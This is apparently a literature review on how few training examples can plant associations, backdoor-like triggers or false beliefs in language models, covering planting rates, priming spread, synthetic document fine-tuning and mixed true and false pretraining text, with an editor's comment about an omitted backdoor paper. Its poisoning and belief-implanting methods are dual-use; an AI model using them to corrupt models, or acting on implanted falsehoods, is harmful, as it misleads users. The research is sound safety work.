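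The lists also differ in completeness. The list of years covers its whole period and the list of Central American countries is complete, but a list of about 80 names can't include every male pop singer. A model that had learned the rule perfectly but chose an obscure singer would be scored as a failure, as would one that had learned a slightly wider rule and mentioned a woman or a rock band. The scoring could therefore explain part of the collapse.

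Singers also had fewer opportunities to vary, because about 64 of each model's 500 poems mentioned a listed singer, compared with about 390 that mentioned a year. Some of the new birds may not be a result of the planted texts, since poems often mention swans and eagles anyway. Sun and colleagues checked that the models did not mention the listed items before fine-tuning, but they describe that check for the unrelated tasks, where birds are less likely to appear.

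Another possible explanation is the size principle from the Bayesian account. Two well-known singers of the same generation fit "male pop singers", but they fit several narrower groups better. Linear readability might also matter if models represent years in a more orderly way than singers, but nobody has probed these categories.

A simple follow-up experiment would plant seven singers and seven years, and replace the lists with a judge that could recognise any singer. The results so far show that ten planted examples can be enough for a model to learn a category, but they do not show which categories need more.

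A small extra experiment suggests that singers are harder but not impossible. Sun and colleagues raised the number of planted examples from 10 to 20 for one model, on a task that asks for a story containing given facts. The share of stories with a listed singer rose from 2.0% to 16.8%, and the share with a listed country rose from 5.0% to 21.4%. They do not report separate figures for old and new names.

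### What counts as ten examples

Six training passes over ten texts with five mentions each exposed the models to the category 300 times. Averaged over the four categories, 50.4% of poems contained a listed item when each planted text had five mentions, compared with 21.1% when each had one.

The training method made an even larger difference. Most of the runs used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In a comparison on three models, planting succeeded in an average of 43.1% of outputs with LoRA and 4.7% when all the parameters were trained on the same data.

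Sun and colleagues explain this as dilution, with the effect of ten examples spread over many more parameters. But the learning rate was also ten times as high for LoRA. Souly and colleagues had found that the learning rate alone can change the number of examples needed severalfold, so the comparison does not show how much of the difference is due to LoRA itself. It does show that the same ten texts can be more than enough or have almost no effect, depending on the training settings.

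The effect also stayed within the task. On unrelated tasks, the listed items appeared in fewer than 0.5% of outputs on average. Some narrow training has broader effects. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models fine-tuned on insecure code or risky financial advice began to behave badly in many unrelated areas.

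In the same paper, models trained on insecure code could also describe their habit of writing it, for instance by stating that their code is insecure.

### One question that unlocks a hundred memorised pairs

One example can be enough to implant an association if the model has already stored everything about the association except its meaning. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Rote Learning Considered Useful* by splitting the learning of new facts into two phases.

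In the first phase, a model memorised 100 pairs of invented names joined by a meaningless symbol, such as "Gene Finley [X] Cody Ross". In the second phase, the researchers fine-tuned the model on a question about some of the pairs, such as "Who is Gene Finley's mother?", with Cody Ross as the answer. They then asked the same question about people who had not appeared in the second phase, and in new wordings.

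The results below are for Qwen2.5-1.5B, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, and for pairs that stood for a work and its author.

| Passes in phase one | Pairs in phase two | Passes in phase two | Accuracy, same question | Accuracy, reworded question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50 | 1 | 38% | 35% |
| 6 | 50 | 1 | 94% | 89% |
| 20 | 50 | 1 | 100% | 98% |
| 20 | 1 | 8 | 100% | 76% |

In the last row of the table, training on one question about one pair, repeated eight times, was enough for the model to answer that question about all the other pairs. Increasing the number of pairs from one to 50 improved only its answers to reworded questions. Thorough memorisation also helped. After three passes the model had not yet learned the pairs properly, and 50 examples in the second phase could not make up for that.

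The count of one excludes the first phase, in which each pair appeared 20 times, for a total of 2,000 presentations. Those pairs included the answer for every test subject. The model learned that a question about mothers calls for the name stored after the symbol; it did not infer Angela Becker's mother from Gene Finley's. One example can therefore be enough here, whereas the Toulouse case requires a rule about stations in France.

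A model might also pass this test by a shortcut, answering any question about a person with the stored partner. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues asked unrelated questions after training on 50 pairs. The probability of the stored partner stayed low on these questions. On the trained question, asked about the pairs left out of the second phase, it rose from 0.18 to 0.79. The shortcut is a greater risk with one pair than with 50, because the model has less to help it distinguish a single question from others.

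The two-phase method also used less text than ordinary fine-tuning. With ten wordings of the question, both reached about 90% accuracy, but the two-phase method used about 100,000 tokens and ordinary fine-tuning about 200,000.

The finding also applies to unwanted associations. Wu and colleagues gave the memorised mother pairs a hostile meaning in the second phase, and the model began to answer abusive questions with the same names. The first phase contained nothing harmful, so a count of harmful examples would have left out most of the training that made the result possible.

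### Studies that vary the number of training subjects

The most direct way to find out how many subjects an association needs is to train the same model on increasing numbers of subjects and plot its accuracy on subjects left out of training. No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this for a new association in a full-sized pretrained model, but the literature is large, so one may exist.

The nearest experiment is in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues, 2026). They trained a small two-layer transformer on artificial sequences about 256 subjects, each with eight attributes, similar to an encyclopedia giving a monument's country, age and style. The test resembled a prompt that lists "Niagara Falls, Canada" and "Colosseum, Italy" and ends with "Parthenon". To answer "Greece", the model has to infer from the earlier pairs that the list is about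 countries.

After pretraining, the model had learned the facts but scored close to zero on this test. Vasudeva and colleagues then fine-tuned it on such lists for some of the subjects and tested it on the rest. Accuracy on the subjects left out of fine-tuning rose steadily as the number of subjects used in fine-tuning grew. It rose at a similar rate when the format of the fine-tuning lists differed slightly from that of the test.

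This curve supports the expectation that more subjects help, but it measures something closer to the second phase of the rote-learning experiment than to the animal labels. The model already had the answer for every unseen subject and was learning a new way to retrieve it. A curve for green station doors or emblem animals could have a quite different shape, and could be checked for the jump in probability that the Bayesian formula predicts.

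Anyone who plots such a curve has to decide what to keep fixed. If every subject appears 80 times, as in the study by Mehri and Schütze, doubling the subjects also doubles the amount of training. *Internalized Experience* (2026), which studies how models learn the rules of planning tasks, avoids this by fixing the number of training steps, so each source is presented fewer times as more are added. Any gain from adding sources then has to come from their variety and outweigh the loss of repetition.

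<!-- For the editor: the results of Betley et al., "Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors", are left out. The research tool marked that paper as not to be used, and the only other page on it reproduces its abstract. If the paper is cleared for use, its results belong after "What counts as ten examples". Also, the first mention of the sports-team paper in that part lacks its S3 marker. -->

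## Fine-tuning experiments that vary what the model already knows

The animal labels were random, so pretraining did not help any model predict them. But most new information agrees with, adds to or contradicts what a model has already learned, and the Bayesian formula implies that this relationship should change the number of examples needed.

Prior knowledge can mean knowledge of the particular fact. A model may already answer that the station door in Lyon is green, have learned nothing about the door, or have learned that it is blue. Researchers study the effect of these differences by training the same model on different facts. Prior knowledge can also mean general competence from pretraining, such as a command of English and a rough idea of what stations and colours are. To study its effect, researchers train a pretrained model and one with no pretraining on the same facts and compare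 the results.

### Known and unknown facts

Many later experiments follow a 2024 study by Zorik Gekhman and colleagues, who sorted facts by asking a model each question repeatedly with different examples in the prompt. A fact is highly known if the model's most probable answer is always right, and maybe known if it is right only some of the time. A fact is weakly known if the most probable answer is never right but a randomly sampled answer sometimes is, and unknown if no answer is ever right.

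Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned the model on questions and answers, varying the proportion of unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than those that agreed with its existing knowledge. It also hallucinated more, giving false answers to questions it could previously answer, and this increased linearly with the number of unknown examples it learned. Stopping training before the model learns them should therefore cause less hallucination.

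Nobody can be sure which real facts a model's pretraining text contained, so *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) used 3,000 invented people, each with a birth year, a death year, a university and a subject of study. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-1.5B about 2,000 of these people through short biographies and kept the other 1,000 unknown. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about unknown people and half of the known people, and tested it on the other half of the known people.

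When all the questions about one attribute, such as university, involved unknown people, the model's accuracy on that attribute fell by more than half. It also lost some accuracy on the other attributes and on a separate set of real-world questions.

The harm depended more on whether the training set also contained known facts about the same attribute than on the number of unknown facts. In one comparison, Dang and colleagues replaced 5% of the known facts about one attribute, covering about 50 people, with unknown ones. Accuracy fell only slightly when the remaining 950 known facts about that attribute stayed in the training set, but it fell steeply when the researchers removed them. The unknown facts made up less than 2% of the training questions in both versions, so neither their number nor their share explains the difference.

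A possible explanation involves attention, the mechanism by which a transformer weighs earlier words when it computes the next one. Dang and colleagues measured how much weight the model gave to the person's name as it began its answer. Both this weight and the model's accuracy fell as the proportion of unknown facts rose. A model that gives little weight to the name will tend to produce an answer typical of the question, regardless of the person.

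Dang and colleagues tested whether attention was the cause by adding a penalty that kept the output of the attention layers close to its original values. The model then hallucinated much less on the affected attribute and on the real-world questions. On the real-world questions, however, the attention weight on names fell even further than without the penalty. They point out that the penalty also blocks the extra attention to names that a model normally learns from known facts. Even so, if accuracy improved while attention to names declined, that attention cannot be the whole explanation.

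The order of the examples also mattered. Dang and colleagues trained a model first on unknown facts and then on known ones, which made up 20% of the total. Its accuracy was close to that of a model trained only on known facts, and higher than that of a model trained on the same mixture in random order. Known facts also helped at 5% of the total, and they reduced errors even on attributes they did not cover.

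Dang and colleagues trained the model on reasoning tasks about unknown people, then tested it on variants that changed the wording, the meaning or both. The damage spread mainly to questions with similar wording.

| Test task, compared with the training task | Tokens in common | Drop in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Identical | 100% | 25.57% |
| Similar wording, same meaning | 97% | 18.80% |
| Similar wording, different meaning | 89% | 16.61% |
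| Different wording, same meaning | 62% | 6.65% |
| Different wording, different meaning | 52% | 5.90% |

Among tasks with similar wording, a change of meaning reduced the damage by only about 2 percentage points, while a change of wording with the same meaning reduced it by 12. The animal labels, by contrast, spread to new places in new wording, and linear readability predicted how well they spread.

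### How far one surprising text spreads

In *How new data permeates LLM knowledge and how to dilute it*, Sun, Aksitov and colleagues (2025) trained models on texts that each contained one of 12 keywords, including "vermilion", "Tajikistan", "electrician" and "haggis". They tracked the keyword in the models' answers, which shows what replaced the correct answers, while a drop in accuracy shows only how many went wrong. After training on a text that associated joy with the colour vermilion, the model also used "vermilion" for the colour of sand, polluted water and human skin.

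The dataset has 1,320 texts, 110 for each keyword. They range from true statements through odd stories and outright falsehoods to scrambled words. Each training run planted a single text, which appeared once per batch of eight for 20 batches in a row, giving 20 exposures, or for 40 batches when the other texts came from Wikipedia.

The researchers call the unwanted spread priming. They measured it with prompts on the same theme as the keyword, such as unfinished sentences about the colour of various things:

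priming score = average of [P(keyword | prompt) after training / P(keyword | prompt) before training]

Because the score is a ratio, a value of 100 could mean a rise from 0.5% to 50% or from 0.001% to 0.1%. The researchers also sampled text from the models and confirmed that the keyword appeared more often when the score was higher.

They then looked for a property of the text that would predict its priming score before any training. Of the eight they tried, including the text's length, how easy it was to read and how well the model predicted it overall, the best predictor was the probability the model gave to the keyword where it appeared in the text. Keywords spread to other prompts when this probability was below about 0.001, and very little when it was higher. The same pattern appeared in Google's PaLM-2 and Gemma models and Meta's Llama models.

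A text can be false or strange without being surprising to the model. A model may give "vermilion" a fairly high probability after a sentence about a bright red pigment, even if the sentence is untrue, so training on it should cause little spread to other prompts. The link between joy and vermilion spread because "vermilion" was so improbable after the preceding words. Even then, the word's probability rose much less on prompts about a different theme, such as jobs or countries.

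In most runs the text appeared in every batch, far more often than a single web page would in ordinary training, so Sun, Aksitov and colleagues also spaced the presentations out. With one presentation every 20 batches, the planted text was one in 160 examples, or about 0.6% of the data. After three presentations, the texts with improbable keywords were already spreading more than the others.

The experiment shows only that three presentations were enough to raise the keyword's probability in a predictable way. It set no success rate, so three is not a threshold count. The spaced runs also used only the smallest PaLM-2 model and a third of the texts.

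### Two ways to reduce the spread

If an improbable keyword causes the spread, making that keyword more probable should reduce the spread. The researchers tested this by rewriting texts so that they led up to the keyword gradually. For example, a text that had abruptly called a ripe banana vermilion now called it bright red-orange first, which made "vermilion" easier to predict but left the claim just as false.

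The researchers rewrote the four texts with the most priming for each keyword, 48 in all, so that they led up to the keyword gradually. The median priming score fell by 75% in PaLM-2 and by 50% in Gemma and Llama, and the models still learned the original text. Some drop was likely anyway, because the researchers had picked the texts with the highest scores, and new versions of such texts will usually score lower. But ordinary rewrites and texts about the claim's consequences reduced priming less, so the gradual lead-up probably caused part of the drop.

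The other remedy changes the training rather than the text. After a training run, the researchers undid the largest 8% of the parameter changes. In PaLM-2, the median priming score fell by 96%, while the model largely retained the planted text and predicted Wikipedia text as well as before. Undoing only the largest 4% had a mild effect. Gemma and Llama gave similar results at 8%. The researchers found the method by accident and do not know why it works.

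### What pretraining is worth in examples

In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) compared models with and without pretraining to measure the value of general competence. They taught the models to add and subtract single-digit numbers but withheld the number zero. The character 0 appeared only at the end of answers such as 10 and 20, so the models had seen the symbol but had never trained on a problem such as 6 + 0 or 3 − 3.

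Both models had 124 million parameters, the size of GPT-2, a 2019 language model. One had first learned English from web text, and the other started with random parameters. To keep arithmetic out of the English text, Zeng and colleagues turned most numerals into words and discarded documents that still contained mathematical symbols, which left 45% of the documents. Words such as "nothing" could remain, so the pretrained model may have had some relevant vocabulary.

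Neither model learned to handle zero when no training problem included it. Two open models with about a billion parameters also failed, although they had trained on far more text. Zeng and colleagues then put between 1 and 1,024 problems with zero into a training set of 10,000. The pretrained model's accuracy on new problems with zero passed 60% with 64 examples (0.64% of the data) and 90% with 1,024 (about 10%). The model without pretraining also improved but consistently needed more examples.

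These counts don't include repetition. Each run lasted 25,000 steps with 64 problems per step, or 160 passes over the training set, so the 64 examples with zero gave the model about 10,000 exposures in total.

To express the benefit of pretraining as a number of examples, Zeng and colleagues compared the two models at equal accuracy. Suppose the pretrained model reaches 60% with 64 examples, while the other model reaches 55% with 128 and 65% with 256. The target of 60% lies halfway between those two scores. The tested counts double each time, so the researchers interpolate on a logarithmic scale, where the halfway point between 128 and 256 is about 181. The saving is then

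1 − (examples with pretraining / examples without pretraining) = 1 − 64/181 = 65%

The real saving, averaged over all the counts tested and five training runs, was 48.5% (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 55.9%), so pretraining roughly halved the number of examples needed. In the Bayesian formula, with r unchanged, halving the number of examples corresponds, for example, to lowering the odds against an association from 1,000,000:1 to 1,000:1.

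The average weights a run with one example the same as a run with a thousand. With very few examples, both models probably score close to their minimum, where small differences in accuracy can produce large differences in the matched count. The 48.5% saving therefore summarizes the whole curve, and the saving at any one accuracy could be different.

The result also depends on which digit is missing. When Zeng and colleagues withheld another digit instead of zero, the pretrained model performed well on middle digits, such as 4 and 5, without any examples. Zero and nine were the hardest. The model's internal representation of a withheld middle digit resembled those of more of the other digits, which may have allowed the model to handle it without examples.

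Arithmetic is a special case because ordinary English helps with it only indirectly. For the railway association, the model learns where Toulouse is during pretraining, and no number of sentences about Lyon could replace that knowledge. A saving of about half therefore cannot be assumed for unseen subjects in general.

### Rarely and widely covered topics

Models know more about some subjects than others, and well-known facts may be harder to change. Peng, Wu and Chen (2025), in *Swallowing the Poison Pills*, compared ten pairs of topics, each from a single field, such as the chip makers Nvidia and Lattice Semiconductor. For each topic, they produced documents with one wrong detail, such as a date, place or name, and fine-tuned models on questions and answers drawn from those documents.

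With 200 altered documents, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's error rate on the altered details rose by 34.9 percentage points for widely covered topics and 53.6 points for rarely covered ones. Peng and colleagues estimate that rarely covered topics need about 40% fewer altered documents to reach the same error rate. The gap remained when they mixed in 49 or 99 times as much clean text, although errors became less frequent.

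This supports the idea that widely covered topics need more planted examples, but the evidence has weaknesses. Peng and colleagues judged coverage by Google searches and Wikipedia page views, which measure public interest rather than the amount of pretraining text. They also counted every wrong answer as a success, so a model that had merely become unsure of Lattice's founding year would count the same as one that had learned the planted year. This could exaggerate the difference between rare and widely covered topics if knowledge of rare topics is easier to disrupt in general.

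Peng and colleagues suggest that a model stores several copies of frequently mentioned facts, so some survive when training changes others. Their comparison of model sizes fits this explanation. With 200 altered documents, errors on widely covered topics rose 37% more in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters than in models with 70 or 72 billion. On rarely covered topics, they rose 64% more in the smaller models.

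Souly and colleagues, by contrast, found that about the same number of planted documents worked in models of very different sizes. The two results may be compatible. Souly and colleagues planted a response to an unfamiliar trigger, so the models had no earlier answer to replace. A larger model may have a better-established answer about Nvidia and therefore need more examples to replace it. The experiments also differed in that Souly and colleagues pretrained their models from scratch, while Peng and colleagues fine-tuned existing ones.

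Implanting errors about a widely covered topic took more documents and caused more errors on related topics. When the error rate for Nvidia had risen by about 42 points, the rate for AMD, a related and equally prominent company, had risen by about 15. When the error rate for a rarely covered topic had risen by about 65 points, the rates for related topics had risen by less than 7.5.

### Why surprising content can be slow to learn and still spread

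These results appear to conflict. Models learn unknown facts slowly, yet an improbable word starts appearing in unrelated answers after three presentations. Knowledge of rarely covered topics is easier to change, and changing it affects neighbouring topics less, even though these topics might seem more surprising.

Part of the conflict comes from assuming that a text about a rare topic must be surprising. In the keyword experiment, the relevant measure is the probability the model gives the planted answer, with a lower probability meaning more surprise. A model that has firmly stored Nvidia's founding year gives every other year a very low probability, but if it has stored little about Lattice, it spreads its probability over many years. By this measure, a false founding year is more surprising for Nvidia, the more famous company.

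The rest of the conflict largely disappears in a simple model of memory that Peng and colleagues use to explain their results. It treats one layer of a network as a matrix W. The matrix multiplies a list of numbers k, which represents the prompt, to produce another list, which represents the answer. If the training text calls for the answer v, one training step changes the matrix by

ΔW = γ(v − Wk)kᵀ

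Here γ is proportional to the learning rate, and v − Wk is the gap between the answer in the training text and the model's current answer. The same change also affects other prompts. For a prompt represented by k′, the answer moves by

ΔWk′ = γ(v − Wk)(k · k′)

The last term is large when the two prompts have similar representations, so the spread to another prompt depends on the size of the gap and on this similarity.

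Suppose each presentation halves the gap, the model answers correctly once the gap is 0.5 or less, and another prompt is similar enough to move half as far as the trained one. An expected fact might start with a gap of 2 and a surprising fact with a gap of 8.

| Presentations | Gap left, expected fact | Gap left, surprising fact | Shift in the other prompt, expected fact | Shift in the other prompt, surprising fact |
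|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.88 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 0.13 | 0.5 | 0.94 | 3.75 |

The model learns the expected fact after two presentations and the surprising fact after four. Yet from the first presentation onwards, the surprising fact shifts the model's answer to the other prompt four times as much as the expected fact does. The surprising fact takes longer to learn because the model's answer has to change more, and it spreads further because each step is larger.

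The same equations fit several other findings. Questions with similar wording probably have similar representations, which would explain why the errors in Dang and colleagues' experiment followed wording. A false detail about Nvidia starts with a large gap, so it should take more documents to implant and affect AMD more. This is still an interpretation, since Peng and colleagues did not report how probable the altered details were before training.

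The equations also imply that learning and spread always rise together, but real models do not always behave that way. Sun, Aksitov and colleagues tracked both over the first five training steps. In PaLM-2, texts the model learned faster also spread faster, but in Llama and Gemma learning and spread were not coupled. Undoing the largest 8% of parameter changes removed most of the spread and little of the learning, which would be hard to explain if the same changes caused both.

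## Training on documents that assert a false fact

A model can learn to repeat one surprising statement and still answer most related questions as before. To implant a false fact more thoroughly, researchers use synthetic document fine-tuning. They have a language model write thousands of varied documents, such as news reports, textbook chapters and academic papers, that all treat the fact as true. They then fine-tune another model on these documents and test whether it relies on the fact in tasks that never mention it.

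In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts this way, mostly one at a time in Llama 3.3 70B. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

For each false fact, Slocum and colleagues began with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, averaging about 500 tokens each. The shared description helped keep the documents consistent. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, they would need to agree on whether the Earth's year was still the same length. The researchers mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages, because models trained on the documents alone tended to bring up the false fact in answers to other questions.

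### How deeply a model believes a fact

In this research, a model "believes" a fact if it behaves as though the fact were true. Slocum and colleagues use "belief depth" to mean how closely an implanted fact resembles one learned in ordinary pretraining. They measure it by generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality is whether the model uses the fact in tasks that depend on it. For the cake fact, these tasks could include writing software for a smart oven, describing safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. The budget depends on the fact only indirectly, because hotter ovens wear out sooner.

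Robustness is whether the model keeps asserting the false fact when challenged. In one test, the model is warned in the prompt that its recent training contained something false and told to reason from first principles. In another, it has to find the errors in a text that contains the false fact. In a third, it has to defend its answer over four turns against a second model that points out contradictions.

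To test how the model represented the implanted fact internally, the researchers fitted linear probes to separate true statements about general knowledge from false ones. They then checked which side of the boundary the implanted fact fell on.

Another language model judged whether each answer agreed with the false fact or the true one. Slocum and colleagues dropped unclear answers, so the reported rates cover only answers that clearly agreed with one of the two.

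### Documents compared with prompts and direct edits

Slocum and colleagues also tried to implant the same facts without training on documents. For prompting, they had a model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions and used the most effective one. For direct editing, they used AlphaEdit, which changes selected parameters so that a given subject leads to a new answer.

Prompted models used the false fact in related tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. Direct editing with AlphaEdit did poorly on nearly every test, and often implanted one consequence of a fact without the rest. The comparison puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, however, because direct editing suits short replacements, such as a new capital for France, and the researchers had to break each long description into dozens of single-sentence edits. Models trained on documents used most of the facts in related tasks and kept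 to them when challenged. In debates with another model, they sometimes tried to persuade it that it was wrong.

Longer reasoning made little difference. Slocum and colleagues implanted six facts in Qwen3-32B, which can reason at length before answering, and let it reason for up to about 1,200 tokens. It switched between accepting and rejecting the implanted fact partway through in at most 10% of cases.

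The probe results were less clear. After either prompting or training on documents, the probes usually classified the false fact as true and the real fact as false. Since prompted models abandoned the same false facts under pressure, passing this test is weak evidence of deep belief.

A stricter test fitted probes to separate true facts from false ones, then applied them to topics left out of the fitting. It used 20 false and 20 true facts implanted in a smaller Llama model, plus 20 facts that were not implanted. The probes classified most of the false facts as false. This does not prove that the model represented them as false, because the synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages do, and the probes may have detected this difference in wording.

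### Plausible and implausible facts

The results depended heavily on how plausible the fact was to begin with. Slocum and colleagues sorted the facts into four categories.

| Category | Example of a false fact | Under challenge | Strict probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Mostly held | Detected none |
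| Event before the data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson refused to join LIV Golf in 2022 | Mostly held | Detected 2 of 5 |
| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane | Mostly held | Detected |
| Blatant error | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often failed | Detected |

The first category is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers chose surprising real events, so a false version in which the event never happened seemed more plausible. The original model often favoured that version without any training.

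Models trained on blatant errors behaved inconsistently. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but correctly called it false when asked to find the mistakes in a text, so a single success rate for "believing" the law would hide the inconsistency.

To predict which false facts training would implant, Slocum and colleagues gave the original model multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability it assigned to the false answer. That probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most of their measures. The model's rating of how plausible each fact was predicted less of the variation. The experiment does not test the Bayesian formula's prediction about the number of examples, because it used 40,000 documents for every fact.

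Belief in six of the facts stayed level or rose as model size increased from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. Peng and colleagues had found larger models harder to mislead, but they used 200 altered documents. The 40,000 documents in this experiment may be well above the number needed to implant a false fact, even in a more resistant model.

### How many documents, and what kind

Slocum and colleagues trained models on 500, 2,000, 10,000 and 40,000 documents. Belief typically appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or 1 million to 5 million tokens. At 10,000, models already showed high belief in the more plausible facts when asked directly, while training on more documents further increased belief in blatant errors.

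These counts come from a single pass over the documents. Repeating a much smaller set, to keep the number of training steps the same, implanted the more plausible facts about as well. Repetition only partly replaced new documents for implausible facts. For one blatant error, belief on open questions fell from 80% with 40,000 documents to 50% with 2,000 repeated documents.

The researchers then rewrote the documents to change one property at a time:

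- **Consistency and directness.** Removing contradictions with the original description, and supporting the fact more explicitly, greatly strengthened belief.
- **Realism.** Making the documents look more authentic mattered much less.
- **Credibility of the source.** Attributing claims to famous institutions, invented ones or nobody made no clear difference. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but that rewrite also made the documents more generic.
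- **Variety.** With 40,000 documents in every run, drawing them from a wider range of document ideas hardly affected direct questions. It greatly improved the tests of generality.

Slocum and colleagues placed a notice at the top of every document stating that it was synthetic and false, and in another version listed the false parts. The notices weakened the model's belief in blatant errors but hardly affected its belief in the other false facts, although it could identify the documents as false when asked. In one experiment, they trained the model on conversations that instructed it to pretend that the fact was true. Once they removed those instructions, the model no longer gave the false answer, apparently because it had learned to play a part under them.

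### The form of the text

The result on variety fits an earlier experiment with much shorter texts. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, invented countries, their capitals and an animal that each capital was famous for. One training set stated each fact plainly in ten wordings, such as "The capital city of Andoria is Copperton."

The other set stated the facts indirectly. A passage might give each of three cities a colour and add that the capital of Andoria was the green one. Andoria then appeared equally often with all three cities, so the model could not find the capital by learning which names occur together.

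Both sets led to perfect scores on direct questions, but not on the other tests. These are the results for Llama 3 8B.

| Training text | Direct question | Multiple choice | Two-step question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 100% | 58.2% | 38.8% |
| Indirect statements | 100% | 98.8% | 92.5% |

A two-step question might ask which animal the capital of Andoria is famous for, without naming the capital, Copperton. The 70-billion-parameter version did no better after training on plain statements, scoring 35.0%.

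The reason may be that the models linked the words without learning how the sentence related them. After training on plain statements, they gave "Copperton" about the same probability after "The capital city of Andoria is not" as after "The capital city of Andoria is". Zhang and colleagues argue that this shortcut predicts the training text well enough to leave gradient descent little error to correct. Resetting the upper two-thirds of the model's layers and training again raised the two-step score from 38.8% to 51.2%, which is consistent with their explanation.

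The advantage of indirect statements was smaller on real facts recently added to Wikipedia, at 74.6% against 61.3% on multi-step questions. The model already knew something about these subjects and had scored 27.4% before training.

A model can also learn more from questions and answers than from articles. In *From Style to Facts*, Zhao, Awasthi and Haghtalab (2025) trained Google's Gemini 1.5 models on new facts in five formats, with about 10,000 characters of text per fact in each. Question-and-answer pairs were best or close to best on every test except those that required reasoning. On those tests, worked reasoning problems were the best training text, but scores stayed fairly low. Models trained on question-and-answer pairs were better at filling in gaps in encyclopedia-style articles than models trained on such articles.

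Zhao and colleagues equalised the amount of text rather than the number of examples. A question and answer may take up one line and concern one fact, while an article covers many facts at length, so 10,000 characters hold many more question-and-answer pairs than articles. The experiment therefore cannot fully separate the effect of format from the effect of the number of examples.

Numbers were harder to learn than categories, though the models' wrong numerical answers usually had the right order of magnitude. For example, one model answered 912 when the correct number of donors was 578. Accuracy fell as the number of facts grew from 20 to 4,000, even though the amount of training grew in proportion.

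Format may matter more when there is little text, which could explain why the success of question-and-answer pairs seems to conflict with the success of synthetic documents. Ten thousand characters is only about 2,500 tokens, or five of the documents that Slocum and colleagues used. They also tried synthetic conversations, which worked as well as documents if the model trained on both sides of the conversation, and less well if it trained only on the answers.

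### Why 500 documents and 10,000 documents are different counts

Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, used 10,000 documents per fact in one setup and 200 to 500 in another. The two setups taught different things, so these counts aren't directly comparable.

In the first setup, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 copies of Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, each on documents about a different false fact. In the second, they trained one copy on documents about roughly 1,000 facts. Each document followed a prompt that stated its fact in a marked space. They then put a new fact in that space and tested whether the model treated it as its own knowledge.

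| | One fact per model | Many facts in one model |
|---|---|---|
| Facts in training | 1 | About 1,000 |
| Documents per training fact | 10,000 | 200 to 500 |
| Documents in total | 10,000 | About 500,000 |
| Documents about the tested fact | 10,000 | 0 |
| Tested fact appears in the prompt | No | Yes |

The 10,000 documents implant a particular fact, whereas the 200 to 500 help teach a general habit of accepting whatever fact appears in the marked space. The model then has to accept a fact it has never trained on. Sutradhar and Roger chose a learning rate at which belief rose only when the prompt supplied the fact. At higher rates, false facts began to affect answers even when the prompt did not supply them. The researchers did not look for the minimum number of examples needed in either setup.

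An answer counted as a success only if it used the fact without citing the prompt as its source. On simple questions about new facts, the success rate was 9% for the original model, 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, with 100 documents per fact.

Adding more documents per fact helped less than adding more facts. In a smaller experiment with 40 training facts, the rate rose from 8% for the original model to 21% with either one or ten documents per fact, 28% with 100 and 32% with 500. The run with 500 documents per fact used 20,000 documents in total, twice as many as the 100-fact run that reached 65%. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different test facts, but it suggests that the variety of facts matters more than the number of documents about each. The size principle makes a similar prediction about varied subjects.

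The setups differed most clearly when a user challenged the model's answer. The user first asked about the fact, then said that reliable sources contradicted the answer, and finally told the model to correct itself. The models trained on a single fact kept to it most often, followed by the model that received it in the prompt, and then the original model with the same prompt. The single-fact models also did better on questions that assumed the true fact.

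Sutradhar and Roger tried to close the gap with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for using the false fact without citing the prompt. The model became more resistant to repeated objections, though still less resistant than the single-fact models, and its answers to questions that assumed the true fact became slightly worse. The reward also targeted the behaviour that the main test measures, so a higher score may partly reflect the model learning not to mention its source.

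Events dated after the original training data ended were among the easiest facts to implant with documents but among the hardest to establish through the prompt. Nothing in the original training data contradicted these events, but nothing there supported them either, and the model's answers tended to mention where the information came from.

### False facts mixed with true ones

In the experiments with one fact per model, all the documents supported the false version. New web text is more likely to contain both the true and false versions. *Layer of Truth* (Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka, 2026) studied this mixture in continued pretraining, which updates an existing model by training it on new text. The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters on texts about 52 facts, such as the capital of France. In each run, 10%, 50%, 90% or 100% of the texts gave the wrong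 answer.

They measured a model's preference as

ΔLL = log P(true answer | question) − log P(false answer | question)

A positive ΔLL means the true answer is more probable than the false one. If a model gives Paris a probability of 80% and Marseille 10%, ΔLL is ln 8, or about 2.1. Churina and colleagues also sorted the models' written answers into true, false and ambiguous.

When 10% of the texts were false, 5% to 9% of the answers were false. The share of false answers rose to between 27% and 33% when half the texts were false, and to between 55% and about 64% at the two highest shares of false texts. The paper's abstract gives more than 55% for all shares from 50% upwards, which does not match its detailed results.

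About 25% to 35% of the answers were ambiguous. Among the rest, the false version made up roughly 10% when a tenth of the texts were false and a little over 40% when half were. These shares are close to the proportions in the new texts, so the models' earlier knowledge may have had little effect.

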